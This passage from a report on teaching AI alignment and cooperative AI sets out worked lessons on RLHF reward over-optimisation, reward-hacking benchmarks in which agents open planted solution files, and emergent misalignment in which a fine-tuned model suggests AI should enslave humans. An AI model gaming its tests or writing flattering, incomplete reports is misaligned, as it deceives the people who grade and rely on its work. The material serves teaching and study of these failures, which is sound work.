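| Oversight of stronger systems | Judge a debate about a text only the debaters have read | Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Check work one could not have done |
| Interpretability | Train a probe, then find what fools it | Steer a model and patch its activity | Decide what evidence from inside a model supports |
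| Evaluation | Score the same answers with two different judges | Audit a model with a planted flaw | Say how far a result reaches |
| Security and misuse | Hide an instruction on a web page, then block it | Attack a defence whose designers respond | Look for what an attacker would try |
| Governance | Find out who could cap glove orders | Draft a rule, then find a way round it | Name who can act, and with what power |

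### Why these topics belong in the core

A course should cover training first, because how to fix a fault depends on where it arose. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. If the glove agent invents a delivery date, it may be imitating a bad example, or it may have earned rewards for sounding certain. Removing the bad example would not help if the rewards caused the error.

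Flawed objectives and unexpected generalisation need different fixes, although they can produce the same behaviour. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that gives harmful details despite being trained to be harmless. The cause is bad generalisation if the people who rated the model's answers would have marked this one down, but a flawed objective if they tended to reward any answer that seemed helpful. A student has to look at the ratings to tell which it is.

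A game can introduce beginners to flawed objectives. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory course that opens with Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player runs an AI that makes paperclips. Students record their milestones and then write two to three pages connecting the game to ideas such as specification gaming. In response to one prompt, they discuss whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its goal can be evil, or whether the responsibility lies with its designers. The game works well as an introduction because players spend an hour or two pursuing a pointless goal themselves.

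Oversight is harder to teach because students have to imagine a system more capable than they are. MAIA expects its participants to compare three approaches. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Task decomposition splits a job into pieces small enough for a person to check. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it will outperform the weaker one. The same week covers AI control, the design of safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against them. An undergraduate class can try debate without computers. Two students read a long contract and argue about what it says, and a third, who hasn't read it, decides who is right.

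Evaluation deserves more time than its single row suggests, because the claims in every other topic rest on it. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a report on using AI to improve a model's alignment training, warns that its tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Anthropic also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Students should learn to look for both limitations in any claimed improvement. They should also learn MAIA's distinction between testing what a model can do and testing what it tends to do. For example, one test might check whether a glove agent can forge an invoice when asked, and another whether it forges invoices unprompted.

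The core includes interpretability because students will encounter claims about what a model "knows", and training a single probe makes most people more careful with such claims. It also includes security because an agent that follows a fraudster's hidden instruction may look misaligned even though nobody has tampered with its goal.

Governance could take up much more of the course. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) proposes a curriculum organised around governance, with law, policy and ethics covered at every stage from data collection to monitoring. That suits a whole degree, but one unit on governance and a governance question in each assignment are more realistic for a single alignment course.

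The proposed core leaves out how several agents interact, which belongs with cooperative AI, and hazard analysis, which safety engineers teach better. It also covers little ethics. Ji and colleagues name four objectives for alignment (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), and the core covers the first three much more fully than the last.

### A model lesson: learning from preferences

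Suppose the glove agent sends the ward manager a report every month, and it can write three kinds:

- Report A lists the orders.
- Report B lists the orders and warns which sizes are running low.
- Report C tells the manager that everything is in stock and leaves out a late delivery.

The hospital wants to improve the reports with RLHF, so it asks staff to read pairs of them and pick the better one. The staff don't visit the storeroom, so they often pick C.

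The next step turns these choices into rewards. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each report *y* a reward *r*(*y*) and assumes that a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability

exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*z*))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(*r*(*y*)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). The chance that *y* is preferred is 50 per cent when the gap is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. Students can also work out the gap from people's choices. If 73 of 100 people prefer one report to another, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many reports, a computer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

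Say the hospital's computer learns rewards of 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. The true values to the hospital, which nobody has measured, are 1, 2 and −2.

The hospital now trains the agent to earn more reward. If it maximised the learned reward alone, the agent would exploit any errors in it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let *p*₀ be the original probability of each report and *p* the new one. The hospital maximises

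expected reward − *b* × Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent hasn't changed and positive otherwise. The number *b* sets how much drift costs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

*p**(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the original probability times exp(reward/*b*).

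Graduate students can prove this in a few lines. Rearranging the solution gives *r*(*y*) = *b* ln(*p**(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + *b* ln *Z*. Substituting this into the hospital's objective gives *b* ln *Z* minus *b* times the divergence of *p* from *p**. The hospital can't change *b* ln *Z*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p**, so *p** is the best choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) substitutes the rearranged formula into the Bradley-Terry model, where *Z* cancels because only differences in reward matter. Developers can then train a model directly on people's comparisons, without building a separate reward model.

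Undergraduates only need to put in the numbers. The agent originally writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With *b* = 1, the student multiplies these by exp(1), exp(1.5) and exp(3), which gives 1.36, 1.79 and 2.01. Dividing each by their total, 5.16, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the results, rounded:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Expected learned reward | Expected true value |
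|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| After training, *b* = 1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| After training, *b* = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 2.6 | −1.2 |

The student should conclude that a rising learned reward is no evidence that the agent is getting better. The hospital's programmers would see the learned reward nearly double while the reports went from useful to harmful. The penalty limits the damage but can't correct the reward, because it discourages every change to the agent, good or bad. The error was in the staff's comparisons. If the staff had checked the storeroom and the learned rewards had matched the true values, the same training at *b* = 1 would have raised the expected true value to about 1.7.

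A good exam question is how high the learned reward for C can go before training at *b* = 1 does more harm than good. The answer is about 1.56, barely above the reward for B, so training can do more harm than good even if staff like C only slightly more than the honest alternative.

Training on the learned reward does harm from the start in this example, but it often helps at first. Suppose the original agent almost never wrote report C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 for the three reports. The expected true value would rise from 1.50 to 1.60 at *b* = 1 and 1.62 at *b* = 0.5, before falling to 0.27 at *b* = 0.25. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this turning point the hacking threshold. It studies a related technique in which a model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Under mild conditions, as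 selection gets stronger, the true reward either only rises, only falls, or rises to a single peak and then falls. A developer who tests only weak training could easily miss the threshold.

Real models show the same pattern. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it over-optimisation, meaning that the model learns too much from one reward and gets worse at everything outside it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary when the reward model gave cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. This method tries to repair the reward directly, and students could imitate it by lowering C's reward in the table.

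The lesson should end with the Bradley-Terry model's most easily overlooked assumption, which is that each report has the same reward for everybody. An accountant might honestly prefer report A and a night nurse report B, and averaging their preferences may suit neither. Social choice theory studies how to combine preferences fairly, but it fits better in a course on cooperation.

### Do real models do this?

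Current models do take this kind of shortcut, and students should see how researchers measure it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 programming tasks and added a folder containing the solution and the tests that would grade the work. A program recorded every time an agent opened these files, so nobody had to guess from the agent's answer whether it had cheated. Five models attempted the tasks under several sets of instructions, including these three:

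| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 16% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet. The agents also cheated more on harder tasks. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction banned reading the files but might allow running them. The hospital's instruction to get a low price failed in the same way, because the agent followed its wording but not its purpose.

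The column without a warning needs a more careful reading because a note in the folder described the files but did not tell the agent to stay out of them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Students could debate whether that counts as reward hacking, which they would first have to define. However, the study detected only the planted shortcut, so the agents may have used others.

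*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers a clue to why models exploit shortcuts by comparing two older models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The two differed in their whole later training, so this is strong evidence of a link with reinforcement learning but doesn't prove that it was the cause. Thaman also found that closing off the shortcuts cut exploitation by 88 per cent without reducing the number of tasks the models solved.

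A course should teach students to be wary of ranking models on any one test. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming tasks with every trace of the answer removed, and most models looked for it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, but the newer Opus 5 opened a planted folder in almost a third of the tabulated tasks that came without a warning. Roth and colleagues compared four of the models they had tested on another test of cheating, and found that GLM-5.2 had cheated most on their own test but least on the other.

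### A second lesson: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits a second lesson. Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways too, whereas reward hacking usually stays close to the task. The original result is striking, and students can learn from later work how many questions such a result can leave unanswered.

In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the retrained model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

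The controls are the part worth teaching. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). If insecure code is harmless when requested for teaching, the flaws alone can't explain the change, and the code's apparent purpose must matter. But a later study of openly available models, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), weakens this argument because it found that the educational version also raised misalignment significantly.

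The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a student who quotes the higher one should mention how the researchers chose the questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each from different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were generally more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in eight models trained on 13 datasets. The studies may not conflict, because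 the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, too few to reveal a threshold at 200 billion. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, which makes it harder to separate real differences from chance.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on how researchers score the answers, normally with another language model as the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, and found rates of 5.9 per cent with unpopular tastes in art and 4.5 per cent with toilet humour. A student who trains a model on insecure code and finds a rate of 6 per cent therefore can't yet conclude that the insecurity of the code caused it.

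A single rate can also hide changes. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced an average score of zero across their eight models on the usual eight questions. But discrimination increased by 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate, and deception increased in every model they tested.

The evidence still supports the claim that narrow training can change behaviour far outside the task. If the hospital retrains its agent to bargain harder, it should therefore also test how the agent answers nurses. The evidence does not show that ordinary retraining usually makes a model malicious, or that an affected model has acquired a stable evil character. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens a villainous persona the model had already learned in pretraining. Others think the model learns an intention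 implied by the training data, and others attribute the change to the training process itself.

Remedies make a good closing discussion. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early prevented misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. But a remedy can hide a problem without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three common remedies that reduced misalignment, though some of it reappeared after particular prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the lengths of the responses explained most of the improvement.

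Students can do this experiment themselves. UChicago includes emergent misalignment in a course on language models, and Harvard set a replication as homework before the first lecture. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, students who wrote up that week, explain that the effect can appear in models with only half a billion parameters. They also describe how a classmate, Valerio Pepe, tested whether good behaviour spreads too. He trained a small model on 6,000 questions about bioethics, and its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

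In the next experiment, Pepe trained the same kind of model on its own answers to ordinary requests, and its score on Betley's questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9. The model had also written the bioethics answers used to train it, so the improvement after bioethics training may have had little to do with ethics. The two experiments used different test questions, so an obvious assignment for the next class is to give the environmental policy questions to the model trained on ordinary answers.

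### Future catastrophes or present harms?

Some teachers would build the course around catastrophes that more capable AI could cause, while others would start with harm that AI is causing now. One reason to focus on catastrophes is that the worst ones might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Roytburg and Miller recount Nick Bostrom's argument that the possible outcomes of superintelligence are so extreme that alignment research has to come first. A practical reason is that courses on responsible AI already cover bias and privacy, so an alignment course that repeats them leaves the rest of the subject untaught.

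The case for teaching present harms is that victims can describe them and students can check the data. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports that many experts wanted fairness, privacy and social impact covered in every technical course. Graduates who had taken a single ethics course or credit felt unprepared when these problems came up at work. By that reasoning, an alignment course should cover these problems itself rather than leave them to other courses. Roytburg and Miller also criticize "safetywashing", which here means treating a good score on a safety benchmark as an answer to a moral question.

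The dispute is smaller in the classroom than in print, because the same mechanism can cause both present and catastrophic harms. A teacher could replace the three glove reports with three replies to someone claiming disability benefit, and the arithmetic would be the same. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), an early analysis of AI courses, asks whether they connect social harms to specific technical mechanisms. The same question is useful for catastrophic harms. This report recommends teaching each mechanism through a present case, then asking students what else would have to be true for it to cause a disaster. For report C, the agent would have to control something much more important than gloves, and people would have to be unable to check the storeroom until it was too late.

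### Theory or experiment?

Training for the field has already split into engineering and theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends ARENA for engineering and the Iliad Intensive, a month-long full-time course, for theory.

Theory can deal with systems that don't exist yet, and the reward formula will still be true when every current model is obsolete. The formula, like the off-switch argument, needs no computing budget. Students can also get quick feedback on their proofs, since *Math for AI safety* points to a growing collection of safety results that a computer has checked line by line. Stanford's course on superintelligence especially emphasises formalising ideas.

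Experiments can produce results that theory does not prepare people for. A student who knew only the reward formula would have no reason to expect that training a model on insecure code could lead it to talk of enslaving humanity. *About This Course*, which describes the 2024 course that gave half its time to idealised models, acknowledges that it is unclear how well the idea of an agent with motives fits a language model. Experiments are also popular. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, the Harvard instructor lists students' small weekly experiments first among the things that were working.

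An experiment without theory can easily mislead, though. Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about what a model does, what practical effect that has, and what inside the model causes it, and they argue that each needs its own kind of evidence. Undergraduates should therefore do both a calculation and an experiment on the same question. After working through the three reports, they could train a small model on a reward with a known error and check whether the true value falls as the formula predicts. If it doesn't, they have to find out which assumption failed. Graduate students can specialise, as long as theorists run at least one experiment and experimenters prove at least one result.

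### Lasting principles or current papers?

A course built on principles can last for years. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, predates the first large language models by decades and is still the standard starting point for RLHF. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which introduces the Harvard course, lists questions that should also stay relevant, such as whether bad behaviour by an AI can always be traced to its data or its objective, and how to get early warning of a catastrophic risk.

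Teachers who prefer current papers can answer that graduates will work on current systems. A student who knows only the principle of reward hacking could not say whether a written warning stops it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that depended heavily on how the warning was worded. Recent papers also give students practice with claims that nobody has tested yet, which will make up most of their professional reading.

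The research on emergent misalignment suggests a compromise between teaching new results immediately and waiting for them to settle. Students taught only the original paper would have had little reason to doubt its figure of 20 per cent, but the matter is still unsettled, so a lecturer who waited could not yet teach it. The paper is more useful for teaching now than when it was new, because students can read it, write down what they believe, and then read the replications. This report proposes keeping the nine topics fixed and assigning each an older paper with critiques of it and a paper from the past year. Exams should test principles and students' judgement of evidence, since the latest numbers will soon be out of date.

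### How should a course present sceptics?

Sceptics of AI safety have different reasons for their doubts, so a single "sceptics' week" tends to misrepresent them. Some think AI will spread through society too slowly to cause sudden disasters. Others accept the concern but doubt the experiments, and still others think the field has chosen the wrong problems.

Harvard's course covered the argument about speed in its first week. Chooi and colleagues report that students read Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. On this view, hospitals and other safety-critical users adopt new technology slowly, and society can handle accidents and misuse with regulation, market incentives and better resilience. The students also read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman within about five years, as the United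 States and China race each other. They objected that the scenario was too detailed to be credible and that real organisations adopt technology more slowly. One of the student authors replied that the danger in the scenario comes from competition and from AI used inside the labs, neither of which requires public adoption.

Assigning both readings is fairer than assigning one with a list of rebuttals, but the discussion was less balanced than the reading list. In the students' notes, every objection to AI 2027 has a reply, and one of those replies is from a co-author. The strongest criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AI 2027 team and has no reply. A lecturer could correct this by inviting a sceptic to answer that criticism, or by having students write the reply Narayanan and Kapoor would give.

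A course should teach doubts about evidence alongside the topics they challenge. Gupta and colleagues mention a comparison between recent studies of scheming AI and research in the 1970s on teaching language to apes, when scientists read too much into a few impressive anecdotes. This comparison would be most useful in the week on evaluation, next to a study it might apply to. Gupta and colleagues want evidence strong enough to base decisions on, but they don't reject the field, so students can also learn from their paper that someone can doubt a result and still take the risk seriously.

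A lecturer may need help from another department to teach the objection that the field has chosen the wrong problems. A sociologist of medicine, for example, might ask why a hospital handed its purchasing to an AI agent and who lost a job when it did. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 2023 course for students with no background in AI. The course combined safety with philosophy and the social study of technology to avoid simply copying the usual online curriculum.

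Students can then test the views against each other. Each student could pick a question on which AI 2027 implies a different answer from Narayanan and Kapoor's, such as how many hospitals will, by the end of the course, let an agent place large orders without approval. They would write down a forecast for each side in the first week and collect the evidence in the last week.

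## What exists for teaching cooperative AI, and what should a course cover?

A lecturer in cooperative AI has fewer ready-made materials than one in alignment. The main introduction is a free online curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Most of the mathematics is in textbooks on game theory and multi-agent systems, some of which predate language models.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum

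The curriculum has eight parts, each a short text with readings and exercises in between. The readings are often single sections of papers. The table gives the required time for each part and one of its exercises:

| Part | Required time | An exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What is cooperative AI? | 1 h 35 min | Define the field in your own words |
| Mixed-motive settings | 2 h | Rank six situations, such as a street market, from most cooperative to most competitive |
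| Large and complex systems | 3 h 45 min | Propose three measures that could have limited the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Cooperative agents | 4 h 30 min | Write instructions that would make an AI agent more cooperative |
| Cooperative infrastructure | 4 h 30 min | Say where contracts and mediators would fail |
| AI for human cooperation | 3 h 30 min | Explain why Polis, an online tool for public debate, doesn't allow replies to comments |
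| Back-fire risks | 3 h 15 min | Look for possible harms from the research in earlier readings |
| Prioritisation | 4 h 15 min | Draft a personal research agenda |

That adds up to a little over 27 hours. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *How to Engage with the Curriculum*, most of the required material has no prerequisites, but most of the optional material does. An appendix links to the background material, so beginners and specialists can take the same course at different depths.

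Anyone can study the curriculum alone, but the foundation also runs it as a facilitated course, most recently from 6 July to 28 August 2026. Participants spent 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week on it and met for a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. The total workload is roughly one and a half European credits. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, earlier participants included a doctoral student in economics, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a computer science lecturer.

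Many students will object in the first week that developers could simply build friendly agents, and the curriculum is at its best when answering them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* argues that developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. In the foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, readers consider whether they would choose an assistant that puts the common good first or one that puts them first. Most people would probably choose the second, so students can see the problem in their own answer. In a later exercise, participants explain why no company would want to be the only one training its agents to dislike unequal outcomes.

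The curriculum is weaker on mathematics. Participants answer the exercises in writing, not code, and the exercises closest to a calculation, such as finding a flaw in a voting rule, are mostly optional. A participant could finish the course without working out what a rational agent would do in a repeated game.

The curriculum also needs updating. Its part on mixed-motive settings still describes language models as accommodating and not very strategic, and says nobody is yet seeing harmful social dilemmas among them. Anthropic's experiments with the flooded job queue and the price-fixing sellers are good reasons to revise that passage. The foundation calls the curriculum a beta version and asks for feedback, so lecturers can report such problems.

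### Summer schools, software and textbooks

The foundation's annual summer school has become smaller and more advanced. In 2025 it brought over 65 students and early-career professionals to a town near London, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025). The 2026 school, in Toronto, had 45 participants. Applicants had to already work in or study the field and submit something they had written about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Events* directs people without such work to the online course first.

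The Toronto participants spent the second half of the week designing projects in teams and looking for weaknesses in each other's plans. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), the winning team studied bargaining between two agents who lack some information. The team asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a "safe Pareto improvement", a change that leaves no party worse off however the agents would otherwise have bargained. The school can't give academic credit, but any lecturer can use the recordings of its talks on YouTube.

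Students can do practical work with Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind. Vezhnevets and Leibo describe it in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* as a tool for building simulated worlds in which generative AI plays the characters. A student could use ordinary sentences to describe two hospitals, a supplier and a shortage, then watch the agents negotiate.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used the Concordia library in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* to test how agents cooperate in situations they have not practised. They argue that earlier tests did not measure this ability. It matters because a purchasing agent, for example, will often deal with strangers. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) released a web interface for Concordia,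 along with its code. Students who can't program can use the interface, so classes in economics or law could run simulations too.

The standard textbook is *Multiagent Systems*, by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Appendix* recommends the textbook's chapters on equilibrium and repeated games, along with parts of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a newer book by Stefano Albrecht and colleagues on agents that learn. *AI, Games, and Markets* (Kroer, 2024), a Columbia course page, links to other free books, including the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* and Kroer's own draft on markets.

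MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) is a graduate course with lecture notes, problem sets and solutions. It covers how to compute equilibria, how hard that is, and how learning agents behave, drawing on AI successes in Go, poker, Diplomacy and Stratego. Three of those games are purely competitive between two players, so a lecturer would need to add examples in which both sides can gain.

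### University courses

At Carnegie Mellon, Vincent Conitzer leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which offered a course of the same name in spring 2025. FOCAL describes the course as a bit broader than the lab's research, which aims to build a game theory suited to advanced AI. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that AI agents differ from the players game theorists usually study, which creates difficulties and opportunities. For example, a company can run a thousand copies of one agent, and an agent might be able to read another's code before deciding whether to trust it. People can't be copied or read this way, so a course that only applies existing theory to AI would leave out some of the most interesting material.

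Kate Larson's 2025 graduate seminar at the University of Waterloo, *Multiagent Systems*, covered both cooperative AI and AI alignment. Students spent the first half of the term on cooperation, social dilemmas, groups and strategic reasoning. They then studied mechanism design and voting, and finished with alignment, RLHF and ways of respecting people's different values.

One student presented each paper for up to 30 minutes, another criticised it for ten, and everyone else had to review it before class. According to the University of Waterloo page, students may not use language models to write these reviews, and a research project counts for 40 per cent of the grade. This format is good training for researchers, but with two papers a week and no problem sets, students practise criticising results more than deriving them.

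In the National University of Singapore (2025) seminar, Tan Zhi-Xuan's students first study how one agent can infer another's goals from its actions, and then how that ability supports help, teamwork and teaching. They later cover norms, institutions and negotiation between agents with different interests. The seminar is ungraded for almost everyone. At Oxford, Christian Schroeder de Witt developed a doctoral course on the frontiers of cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Events*, the programme for the 2025 summer school, calls it the first in the world.

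Undergraduates have less choice, though some can learn the foundations in courses that aren't labeled cooperative AI. Carleton University's *Multiagent Systems* (2026), open to undergraduates and graduates, covers voting, auctions and the fair division of resources.

Together, these materials cover nearly everything a course needs, but none combines the mathematics with experiments on current agents. There is also no obvious counterpart to ARENA, whose notebooks test a student's code step by step. The available exercises are hard to grade because few have model answers. A lecturer could already discuss the foundation's questions in class, but would have to write most of the exam.

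### Eight topics for a core

This report proposes a core of eight topics. The table gives a question to introduce each one and a place to start reading:

| Topic | Question for students | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Why do both glove agents order 200 boxes? | Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook |
| Repeated play | Would they do so if they met every month? | *The Evolution of Trust*, a free browser game by Nicky Case |
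| Commitment | What would make a promise to order 100 believable? | The foundation's part on back-fire risks |
| Learning agents that influence each other | What if each agent adapts to the other? | Albrecht and colleagues' textbook |
| Mechanism design | What rule should the supplier set? | The foundation's part on infrastructure |
| Social choice | How should three wards choose one brand? | *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* |
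| Large populations | What if 100 agents react to the same shortage? | The foundation's part on complex systems |
| AI as an aid to human cooperation | Could AI help the hospitals' managers agree? | The foundation's part on human cooperation |

Undergraduates can study every topic with school algebra and some probability. Graduate students should also prove the main results and write their own learning agents.

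### A model lesson: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two hospitals' agents order gloves from the same supplier every month. To keep the arithmetic simple, the lecturer uses points instead of dollars. If both agents order only what they need, each gets 3 points. If both hoard, each gets 1. If only one hoards, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single month, hoarding is better whatever the other agent does. Over many months, an agent also has to think about how the other will respond. Suppose a point next month is worth *w* points today, a point the month after is worth *w*², and so on. The weight *w* can stand for patience or the chance that there will be another month.

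Now suppose both agents follow a simple strategy. Each orders fairly until the other hoards, and from then on it hoards forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. An agent facing it can do one of two things:

- Keep ordering fairly. This is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*).
- Hoard now. This is worth 5 points at once and 1 point in every later month, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

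Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that fair ordering is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*. Rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Hoarding gains 2 points once, then loses 2 points every month after that. If *w* is 0.9, fair ordering is worth 30 points and hoarding 14, but if *w* is 0.3, fair ordering is worth 4.3 and hoarding 5.4. The threat to hoard forever is also believable, because once the other agent hoards every month, hoarding earns 1 point a month and fair ordering earns nothing.

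A good follow-up question is what happens if both agents know the contract ends in December. Neither has anything to lose by hoarding in December, so both will. Nothing they do in November can change that, so they hoard in November too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Cooperation in this model depends on neither agent knowing which month is the last.

### Why learning agents may not find cooperation

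The calculation shows that two agents who already use the grim trigger have no reason to stop, but not how they would come to use it. Two agents who always hoard also have no reason to change on their own, however much they value the future. At the Toronto summer school, Caspar Oesterheld spoke about the problem of which stable outcome agents will reach when there are several.

A simple learning agent often reaches the worse one. Suppose an agent ignores the past and repeats whatever has earned it most. If its partner orders fairly with probability *q*, fair ordering earns 3*q* on average and hoarding earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Hoarding earns 1 + *q* more, so the agent learns to hoard whatever its partner does.

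Memory helps only if the agent meets partners who retaliate. Suppose a share *g* of possible partners use the grim trigger and the rest always hoard. Graduate students can show that an agent does better with the grim trigger than with constant hoarding only if

*g* > (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1).

For *w* = 0.9, the grim trigger breaks even when one partner in 17 uses it. For *w* = 0.6, half of all partners must use it, even though cooperation is stable at that value according to the first calculation. A population that begins with few grim-trigger players may therefore never start to cooperate.

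Agents also have to experiment to learn, and under the grim trigger a single experiment with hoarding ends cooperation permanently. If each agent tries hoarding in 5 per cent of months, the first trial comes after about ten months on average. Cooperation would survive under a more forgiving strategy, but the agents would have to learn that strategy too.

In a 2018 paper on Waterloo's reading list, Jakob Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a model of how its next move would affect what the other agent learned. Two such agents learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. Influencing what another agent learns, instead of just responding to what it does, is called opponent shaping.

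Students should see that opponent shaping can also be selfish. The foundation's part on cooperative agents gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 points for a shared evening at their favourite, 1 for a shared evening at the other's, and nothing if they split up. If the Stravinsky fan always chooses Stravinsky, a Bach fan who learns by trial and error will never be rewarded for choosing Bach and will give it up. If both insist on their favourite, each waits for the other to learn, and they spend every evening apart.

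### A class experiment with language-model agents

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices in it may reflect game theory, advice on being nice or the wording of the prompt. Students can try to separate these influences.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) is a good study to build on. It tested seven open models by having two or three copies of the same model repeatedly play one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The number of past rounds the agents could see varied from 0 to 80. The agents were told that another round was very likely (99 per cent, for instance) and that they should maximise long-term rewards. The study reports that longer memory weakened the agents' intention to cooperate.

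This result is surprising given the calculation above. A 99 per cent chance of another round is far above the 50 per cent that the grim trigger needs, at least with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One round of memory is also enough for the strategy, since an agent can cooperate whenever both cooperated last time. In theory, then, there is no reason to expect seeing 80 rounds to be worse than seeing one.

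For a class version, this report proposes six conditions. Students tell the agents that the chance of another month is either 30 or 90 per cent, and show them no history, the last month, or the last 20 months. With 20 games per condition, the whole experiment takes about 1,400 decisions on average, which is cheap with a small model. Before running it, students write down what perfectly selfish and rational agents would do:

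- With a 30 per cent chance of another month, they would hoard.
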